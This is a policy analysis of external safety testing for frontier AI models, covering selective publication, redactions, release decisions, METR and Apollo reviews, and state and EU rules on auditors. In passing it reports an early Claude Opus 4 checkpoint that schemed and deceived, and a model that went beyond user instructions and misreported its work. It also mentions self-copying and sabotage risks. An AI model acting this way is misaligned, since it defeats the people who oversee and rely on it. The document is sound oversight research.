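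A developer would usually prefer the lowest score on a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that scores 45 or more. With the same standard error of 5 points, a model whose true score is 50 has about a 16% chance of scoring below 45 on one test. If the developer runs ten tests, the chance that at least one score is below 45 rises to about 82%.

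Approval rights let a developer publish only the favorable reports. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its developer hires three evaluators, each of whom independently misses half of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 5% of safe ones. The developer publishes one clean report if any of the three finds nothing. A dangerous model would get such a report 87.5% of the time, so the report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to 8.9%. Readers who thought there had been only one test would wrongly lower it to 5.5%. If all three evaluators had to publish and all three found nothing, the chance would fall to 1.6%.

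Developers could prevent much of this confusion by disclosing how many evaluators they hired and how many tests they ran, even if some findings had to stay private.

### Reasons to keep some findings private

Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends openness by default but explains when evaluators should hold information back. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that some biology and cybersecurity tests contain detailed instructions for making weapons or attacking computers. A full account of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards could also help others do the same.

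Publishing a test can also make it useless, because its questions may end up in the training data for later models. ISED suggests keeping a large part of each test private, because developers can use the public part to generate similar questions for training.

Developers also need to protect trade secrets. METR says it is valuable for companies to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check reports for accidental disclosures. A developer that expected everything it shared to become public would probably share much less with evaluators.

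But evaluators can often withhold hazardous details without hiding their conclusions. For example, SecureBio reported that a model had found a way to evade DNA-screening software, but didn't publish the method. ISED suggests that evaluators who can't release a dataset explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps include some invented examples. Hazardous details are therefore a good reason to remove particular passages, but not to let developers approve everything an evaluator writes.

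The conflict is harder to resolve when the conclusion depends on secret evidence, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Evaluators don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so outside researchers need the evidence to challenge an evaluator's interpretation, even if they trust the evaluator's honesty.

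### Ways to publish without revealing secrets

Evaluators can publish a statement on redactions with every report. A good statement would explain how much the developer removed, from which parts and for what kinds of reasons, and how the conclusions depend on the missing material. METR did much of this in its Anthropic assessment, which includes a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

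Statements about redactions are most useful if evaluators include them in every report, even when the developer removed nothing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a report without one is complete or the evaluator couldn't mention the redactions. A statement can help readers decide how much to trust the conclusions, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

Governments could receive fuller reports than the public does. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers, who need to know exactly how a safeguard failed so they can fix it. A government institute with the full report could check whether the public version was misleading, much as METR did with Anthropic's August report. If the institute received the results of every test, it could eventually measure selective publication, as Turner and colleagues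 did.

thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see METR's full assessment. A subpoena could help with an important case, but lawmakers have to know that a report exists before they can demand it. If developers had to submit every report automatically, unfavourable ones would be harder to hide. The public would still have to trust officials to recognise a problem and act on it.

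Contracts can also set a publication date. Without one, a developer could argue about redactions until long after releasing the model, when the findings would be much less useful. METR's one-week notice for the Frontier Risk Report gave companies time to point out errors without letting them delay publication.

Computer security researchers have used publication deadlines for years. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI evaluator might need a much shorter deadline if people are about to start using the model. Some details, such as certain instructions for making weapons, should never become public. But the contract could require the evaluator's conclusions to be published on the agreed date, with disputed passages blacked out until the two sides resolve the dispute.

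## How developers use the results when deciding on release

An accurate, detailed and public finding can still have no effect on a release. The effect depends on what the developer was prepared to do in response, which companies seldom explain in detail. Anthropic did explain this for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025.

### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards and security measures that get stricter as models become more capable. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level. In the models' system card, Anthropic describes how it chose the level:

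1. Staff tested several checkpoints during training, including helpful-only versions.
2. An internal team wrote a report on the models' dangerous abilities, including every score that any checkpoint had achieved.
3. A second internal team criticised the report.
4. Anthropic gathered evidence from outside testers along the way and consulted outside experts about the final results.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, chose the level. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had oversight.

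The people deciding on release therefore received external results as one of several kinds of evidence. In its description, Anthropic doesn't mention any external result that would have stopped the release by itself. If the model had crossed a threshold, the company would have had to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it.

Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons such as biological ones, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with the stricter Level 3 protections as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 with Level 2. In explaining the decision, Anthropic mentioned that several outside testers had found Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from any model they had tested before. This outside evidence probably contributed to the stricter protections, although Anthropic's own tests also supported them.

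The effect of an inconclusive external test depends on the developer's rule for uncertain cases. If the developer adds protections unless it can rule out a danger, an inconclusive test leads to more protection. If it adds them only when someone has demonstrated the danger, the same test leads to no added protection, and the developer benefits from giving evaluators too little time to reach a conclusion.

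### When a result can change a decision

In the earlier example of a test that misses half of all dangers, a clean report lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 5.5%, and a report of danger raised it to about 53%. A developer willing to release at any chance below 20% would release after a clean report and hold the model back after a report of danger. But a developer that would accept a 60% chance would release either way, and one that would accept only 2% would hold the model back either way. The test couldn't change either of these two developers' decisions, however well the evaluators ran it.

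A result that doesn't affect the release decision can still be useful. Developers use external results in four main ways, and may use one result in several of them:

| Use | What the developer does | What would show outsiders that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Releases, restricts or holds back the model depending on the result | A rule published in advance, or a delay that the developer attributes to the result |
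| Correcting | Retrains the model, strengthens its safeguards or improves its own tests | A repeat of the test on the corrected version |
| Checking its reasoning | Revises its argument that the risk is low | The reviewer's objections and both versions of the argument |
| Supporting a public claim | Cites the result after making the decision | The evaluator's own account of what it tested and found |

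### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, Fortune (2025) reported when the model came out. Apollo gave this advice because the model tended to scheme and deceive, according to Wiggers (2025) in *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude*. The advice became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its own safety report.

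Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. It says early versions gave inconsistent answers between conversations, played undesirable characters and sometimes agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. It says several rounds of further training largely resolved these problems.

Apollo advised against releasing an early checkpoint, and Anthropic released a later version, so the release did not go against Apollo's advice. It is also unclear whether the advice stopped a release, because developers don't normally release early checkpoints. Anthropic was running its own tests throughout training and might have made the same corrections without Apollo.

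For dangerous abilities, Anthropic counted the highest score from any checkpoint, even if the final model scored lower. For bad behaviour, it instead relied on later training to fix problems found in the early version. This is reasonable, since a company can train a model to behave better, but it makes testing the final version essential. Apollo could have repeated its tests on that version, but there is no sign that it did so before the release.

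A repeat test would ideally include some new scenarios. If a developer trains a model on situations like those in the original test, the model may learn to behave well in them without becoming more honest elsewhere. Anthropic seems aware of this problem, since its sabotage risk report on its summer models (Anthropic, 2025) includes an appendix on how early alignment tests influenced training.

Outsiders got a further look only after release. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on 28 October 2025, five months after Opus 4's release. For the review, METR asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early checkpoints, what the company had done about it and whether that had worked. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. It also thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of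 "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal, though it considered this unlikely.

### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI got outside advice earlier in the process for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI notes in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and that the company couldn't then add protections or withdraw access.

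Before releasing the model, OpenAI itself fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to find out whether an attacker could push it over OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method using a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

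OpenAI required METR's recommendations to be relevant to catastrophic risk, to concern better elicitation or additional tests, and to be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could get. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI implemented is:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
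|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented all but one of the urgent recommendations and only three of the other 11. OpenAI's model card puts the total implemented at nine. The difference may come from the remaining urgent recommendation, which METR considered partially addressed.

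Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might determine whether OpenAI rated a model "High", and asked for extra checks on it. OpenAI fixed faults that had made scores too high and ran all the models again. Also at METR's suggestion, it trained gpt-oss on biology procedures with deliberate errors, which made the test of what an attacker could achieve more demanding. The first change would tend to lower gpt-oss's score and the second to raise it, so METR was improving the measurement without pushing for a particular answer.

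OpenAI didn't fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". It first replied that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had written down before the tests. It didn't share the limits, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

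METR helped OpenAI measure the model better but did not learn what result would have changed the model's rating. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company followed its thresholds exactly.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In its most critical review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research.

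Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. It asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that this was far too coarse. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, they could still all have chosen the lowest answer.

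Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said so. It also pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could push the result downwards. From the summaries it had read, METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

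METR then wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one of the revised version it expected from Anthropic. In the second, METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to explain the missing answer and to call the improvements "modest". These revisions would make the report more accurate but wouldn't provide the missing evidence. METR kept its objections to the survey's design and its larger complaint that AI could dramatically speed up AI research long before it fully automated the work.

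METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Its reasons for agreeing included its own evaluations and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so METR's agreement can't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence when it decided to release it.

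METR started the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, so it couldn't have affected the original release. The review could still have led Anthropic to restrict the model afterwards or to use a better survey next time. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

Other reviews also led Anthropic to change its arguments. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. During the 2025 sabotage review, METR's list of objections shrank from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor ones, even though a few of the final objections were new. Readers who see only a final report miss this improvement and may think the developer's first argument was better than it was.

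### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two sections of the next report, which covered models up to 15 July. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the text, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the argument made sense but couldn't examine the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

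METR had far more information for the other review, because its staff were also carrying out the 11-week investigation described earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though Anthropic had said it didn't believe so.

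The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. The disagreement matters because crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger protections. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic should have had these protections in place by July. METR published its view on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered.

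Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company had also changed the threshold since February. There can be good reasons for this, and METR had complained in its previous review that Anthropic was paying too little attention to acceleration short of full automation. But when a developer can both revise a threshold and judge whether a model has crossed it, outsiders need the dates of both decisions to tell whether one influenced the other.

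Anthropic chose to invite METR. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't done so when the report came out, and thought it should at least request one next time. A request from the Trust would have given the reviewer a client other than the managers whose argument it was reviewing.

A developer may also need to reconsider a release because of something it learns later. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had missed for eleven months, and changed a past risk rating as a result. External tests that assumed the classifiers were working would also have needed review.

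### Releases that companies delayed or restricted in 2026

Developers sometimes hold models back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for doing only what it was authorised to do and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had become more persistent, which made it better at finishing hard tasks but more likely to go beyond what the user asked for.

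Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers found these problems in internal testing. Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. It followed weeks of reports about OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

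Dario Amodei said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, until it had stronger safeguards in June (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He said Anthropic probably lost much of its several-month lead over competitors as a result. On 30 November, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was delaying its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

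These decisions are good evidence that both companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that external evaluators can cause a delay. The companies explained the decisions by citing their own standards and safeguards, and it is hard to find a publicly documented case from 2026 in which an outside finding delayed a release. The closest may be GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI strengthened after testing that included Irregular's. OpenAI also had its own results, so it is unclear how much Irregular's contributed to that decision.

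There is an innocent explanation for the lack of publicly known cases in which an outside test delayed a release. A developer's own staff work with a model for months and have better access, so they should find most serious problems before an outside evaluator starts a two-week test. A company could therefore take every outside result seriously and never delay a release because of one. But the public record would look much the same if the company had received a troubling result and either delayed the launch without mentioning the evaluator or released the model anyway.

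### How system cards describe outside work

Most readers learn about an external test from the system card, which the developer writes after deciding to release the model. Even an accurate sentence in the card can make an evaluator's work seem to support more than it did.

Anthropic called METR's external findings on Claude Opus 5.5 "consistent with" its view that AI hadn't doubled its pace of development, but METR hadn't set out to judge whether it had.

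A test result can be "consistent with" a developer's view but barely support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer believes its research has not doubled in speed, and its model fails a set of hard research tasks. That failure would be 80% likely if the developer is right and 70% likely if research speed has doubled. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the developer is right at 53%. The developer could instead report the evaluator's own estimate of the speed-up, with its range, or say that the evaluator didn't make one.

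Summaries can also omit the limits of a finding. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models with respect to two dangers: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate without permission. If a developer shortened this to "METR found the model low-risk", readers might assume that METR had also tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

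Counts of adopted recommendations have a similar weakness. It is useful to know that OpenAI adopted nine of 17 recommendations, but in that total a request for an extra graph counts as much as a request to publish the criteria for a dangerous model. The total also doesn't show that METR had no say in whether to release the weights.

Anthropic's disclosure of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 is a better example. It told readers that Apollo had objected, what Apollo had objected to and that Apollo had tested an early version. Developers could routinely publish a short statement from the evaluator, in its own words, on which version it tested, what question it tried to answer and whether it had seen the final model. The developer could reply underneath.

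### Do tests that can't stop a release mainly reassure people?

Developers treat external tests as a supplement to their own work. They know the most about the model, its safeguards and its planned uses, and they are responsible if something goes wrong. An evaluator that studies one danger for two weeks can't weigh everything else. In the gpt-oss review, for example, METR looked at two categories of risk and had no mandate to consider the benefits of an open model. A company that let one evaluator make the release decision could also blame that evaluator for the consequences.

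Critics reply that a test with no power over the release mostly makes the company look careful. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also finds the claim that METR is a meaningful check so implausible that making it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes the milder point that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators investigate.

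Gyges is right about evaluators' authority. Nothing in the cases above suggests that METR or Apollo could have stopped a release the company wanted. But evaluators can have a worthwhile influence on a company without a veto, even if they never delay a launch. METR got OpenAI to correct a faulty biology test, found a misreported survey answer at Anthropic and publicly disagreed with the company about a threshold.

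It is a problem when a company presents this kind of help as permission to release a model. "METR suggested improvements to our tests" and "METR checked our argument after release" are both useful claims, but neither means that the company would have withheld the model if METR had found something worse.

### What a developer could commit to in advance

A developer could show that an external test can affect its release decision by publishing beforehand how it will respond to each possible result. For example, it could promise that if a model covertly works against its developers in more than 1% of an evaluator's runs, it will not release the model until the evaluator has retested a corrected version. It would also need to say what happens if the test is inconclusive, who can make exceptions, and how soon it will publish the reasons for them.

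Such a promise would let outsiders learn something from the release itself, even if the report stayed secret. In the example where a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, suppose everyone knows that the developer will hold the model back if the evaluator reports a danger. If the model is released, the evaluator must have reported no danger, and the chance of danger falls to 5.5%. If the developer would release the model regardless of the evaluator's report, the chance stays at 10%. If outsiders think there is an even chance that the developer would ignore a bad result, the chance of danger falls only to about 7.9%.

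METR suggests that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because new tests appear and old ones become too easy, METR also proposes a compromise in which the developer updates its thresholds regularly but shares them with the public or external reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for gpt-oss, but it could have met this standard by showing them to METR at the start. In its 2025 sabotage review, METR similarly asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed Anthropic's conclusion if the results had been different.

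Developers have reasons to resist binding release thresholds. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that can't depart from it might have to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, who has criticised Anthropic's safety record, objected that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company could keep some flexibility by allowing exceptions that it must explain publicly, so that outsiders could count them.

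The threshold also has to be one a model might plausibly cross. A promise to hold back any model that deceives its developers in every run would be easy to keep, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from seeing it kept. Evaluators could help by stating, before testing starts, whether their test could detect a model just over the threshold in the time they have.

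## Standards, laws and pledges that set the conditions

A developer that sets its own release threshold can also drop it, and an evaluator that negotiates good terms with one company has to negotiate again with the next. Rules that applied to every developer would be more dependable. By December 2026 several sets of rules existed, but most were voluntary, and some of the new laws would have little effect before 2028.

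### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for risks of large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty, which includes testing by external evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break this part of the Act, so the Code carries more weight than an ordinary pledge.

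The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed their own. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tracked these laws up to October 2026 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

| Measure | Status | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
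| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | Auditors can apply for a state designation |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; registration by 2029 | No | Auditors on a state register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No | Up to five organisations in a pilot scheme |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, above certain sizes | For the largest developers, organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |

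Illinois is the only state in the table that will require outside scrutiny, but it will require an annual audit rather than a test before each release. A company that releases a model every two months would release about six models between audits.

California will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to use them. An older state law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which third parties were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer can therefore skip external testing, but it must disclose that it did. The designation scheme is partly preparation for stricter rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill behind the scheme, explains that the state would need a way to identify reliable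 auditors if it ever made audits compulsory.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before a House committee. The bill would require an annual audit of whether large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. For very large developers, it would also require an assessment every six months of whether the framework is good enough. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the revenue thresholds as $50 million for large developers and $5 billion for very large ones.

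Dario Amodei proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, which is one of the riskiest internal uses of a model. Even 60 days include about 43 business days, enough for a 20-day test, two weeks of corrections and a shorter repeat test. No developer has to follow these proposals.

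The remaining texts are voluntary. Evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum wrote the AEF-1 standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes what the forum's members do or are considering and says that no prescribed standards exist yet. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU produced *Best Practice* (July 2026) through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, with the second, AAL-2, as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

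The next table compares the terms. "No rule" means that the text leaves the matter to the developer and the evaluator.

| Text | Payment | Access | Time | Publication | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law, or backed by law** | | | | | |
| EU Code of Practice | No financial dependence on the developer; no rule on who pays | "Adequate", with model internals where appropriate | At least 20 business days, as an example | Reports go to the EU's AI Office; confidentiality terms still apply | Developer must consider the results |
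| California SB 813 | Market-rate fees allowed, but not tied to results | No rule | No rule | No rule on audit reports | None; an audit can be evidence in court |
| **Voluntary** | | | | | |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Disclosed, and never tied to results | Near-final model and one without safeguards, on request | Evaluator discloses the length | Developer can't remove unfavourable findings | No rule |
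| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | "Minimum information necessary" | No minimum | No rule | Should inform the developer |
| International Network | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule on rights | No rule |
| AAL-2 (proposal) | Evaluator has other income; terms are public | Grey-box, with records and interviews | Months | Summary or redacted report for the public | Auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules |

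The government network's row is nearly empty because its guidance is about how to run a test. The guidance covers automated tests of ability but leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator could follow all of it even if the test was far too short and the developer then withheld the results.

### Who may pay

Among the enacted laws, SB 813 has the clearest rule on payment. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated auditor can accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it is assessing, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The auditor must also have no operational or management dependence on the company. The EU Code defines independence similarly but also rules out financial dependence, which is harder for a small evaluator with one big client to meet.

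California's rule may not be enough, because a company can still choose a lenient auditor and the market rate may be too low to pay for an honest audit, as it was in Gujarat.

According to CalMatters, AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a client while working on that client's audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company a month after the audit could still go easy on it. US banking law goes further by making certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to this rule and suggests similar waiting periods for AI evaluators.

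Under all the enacted rules covered here, developers can still choose their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would ban payment by the audited company, but only at their third level and above. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. If a company disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would choose new evaluators who had no part in the original work and pay them from a protected reserve.

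### How much access, and for how long

Developers that sign the EU Code agree to have qualified external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They must give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Access can include activations, output probabilities, the raw chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". The Code doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer that offers only black-box access can argue that this was enough for the risk in question.

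The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and methods. None of the four pre-release tests compared earlier lasted that long. They didn't necessarily break the Code, because the 20 days are an example, not a minimum. But a developer that allows only four days should have to explain why that is adequate.

A signatory can go without external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

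The first exception means that minor updates don't need a month of testing, but it relies on the developer's own comparison of the two models. The second exception could be a large loophole because the field has so few specialists, and a developer that offers poor terms may find that nobody suitable accepts. The Code would be stronger if a search counted only if the developer had offered adequate terms.

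The Frontier Model Forum, writing from the developer's perspective, says that developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information they need. Limiting information this way is sensible security practice if both sides agree on what the assessors need, but the developer decides if they disagree.

Brundage and colleagues instead start from the conclusion an audit is meant to support. Their AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas AL1 to AL3, described earlier, measure only access to a model.

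| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an API, some documents, key staff | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to elicit | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
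| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with white-box access; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and call it the peak of current practice. They don't think anyone can yet carry out the top two levels. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

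An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and might conclude that three weeks of API testing found no evidence of a danger. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one the public gets. This could have answered some of the questions in earlier cases, such as whether an early checkpoint matched the released model. The many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but whose organisations could gain business from more auditing.

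Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to settle disputes over access. Before testing, the evaluator would write down what access it needs and why, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would decide. They borrow parts of this process from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their requests are necessary and proportionate.

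They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Currently, a developer that withholds information can hope the evaluator will report finding nothing wrong. The developer would gain much less from withholding information if the evaluator reported "insufficient evidence" instead.

### Publication and release decisions

Signatories of the EU Code must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must attach any available reports from external evaluators and explain how they chose those evaluators, or justify having used none. This makes it harder to hide the choice of a lenient evaluator or the existence of a test, two problems described in earlier sections. But signatories must attach reports only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract can still keep a finding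 from the regulator.

The Code has firmer terms for tests after release. Signatories give some external evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A similar limit for tests before release would have to be shorter, since some recent releases were about 30 business days apart.

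SecureBio's practices, which build on AEF-1, require it to say whether any redaction in a report affects its conclusions. SB 813 has a comparable rule for the annual reports that designated auditors will send to the state. The auditors can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law has no such rule for the audits themselves, where outsiders need one more.

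*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also opposes redactions that hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it suggests that exit clauses could let developers withdraw from an evaluation before publication. If the evaluator couldn't disclose the withdrawal, a developer could withdraw to avoid a damaging report instead of redacting it, which would undo much of the benefit of the redaction rule.

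The rules are weakest in ensuring that a test result can change a release. Under the EU Code, the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Commission can intervene under the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an emergency order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million. According to PolicyRisk, the bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

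Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similarly high bar for government action. Kalkar and colleagues object that such bills leave out the more common harms of AI, such as those from a tool that screens job applicants, and they want evaluations of particular uses as well as of models. This is a fair objection about which risks to test for. A bar set at imminent catastrophe also causes a separate problem for pre-release testing, because evaluators seldom have enough evidence to show that a catastrophe is imminent. A finding like METR's, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, probably wouldn't meet that bar.

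Some laws affect how courts treat audits. Connecticut's scheme lets companies that pass verification use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The change removed a strong reason for developers to look for the most lenient certifier.

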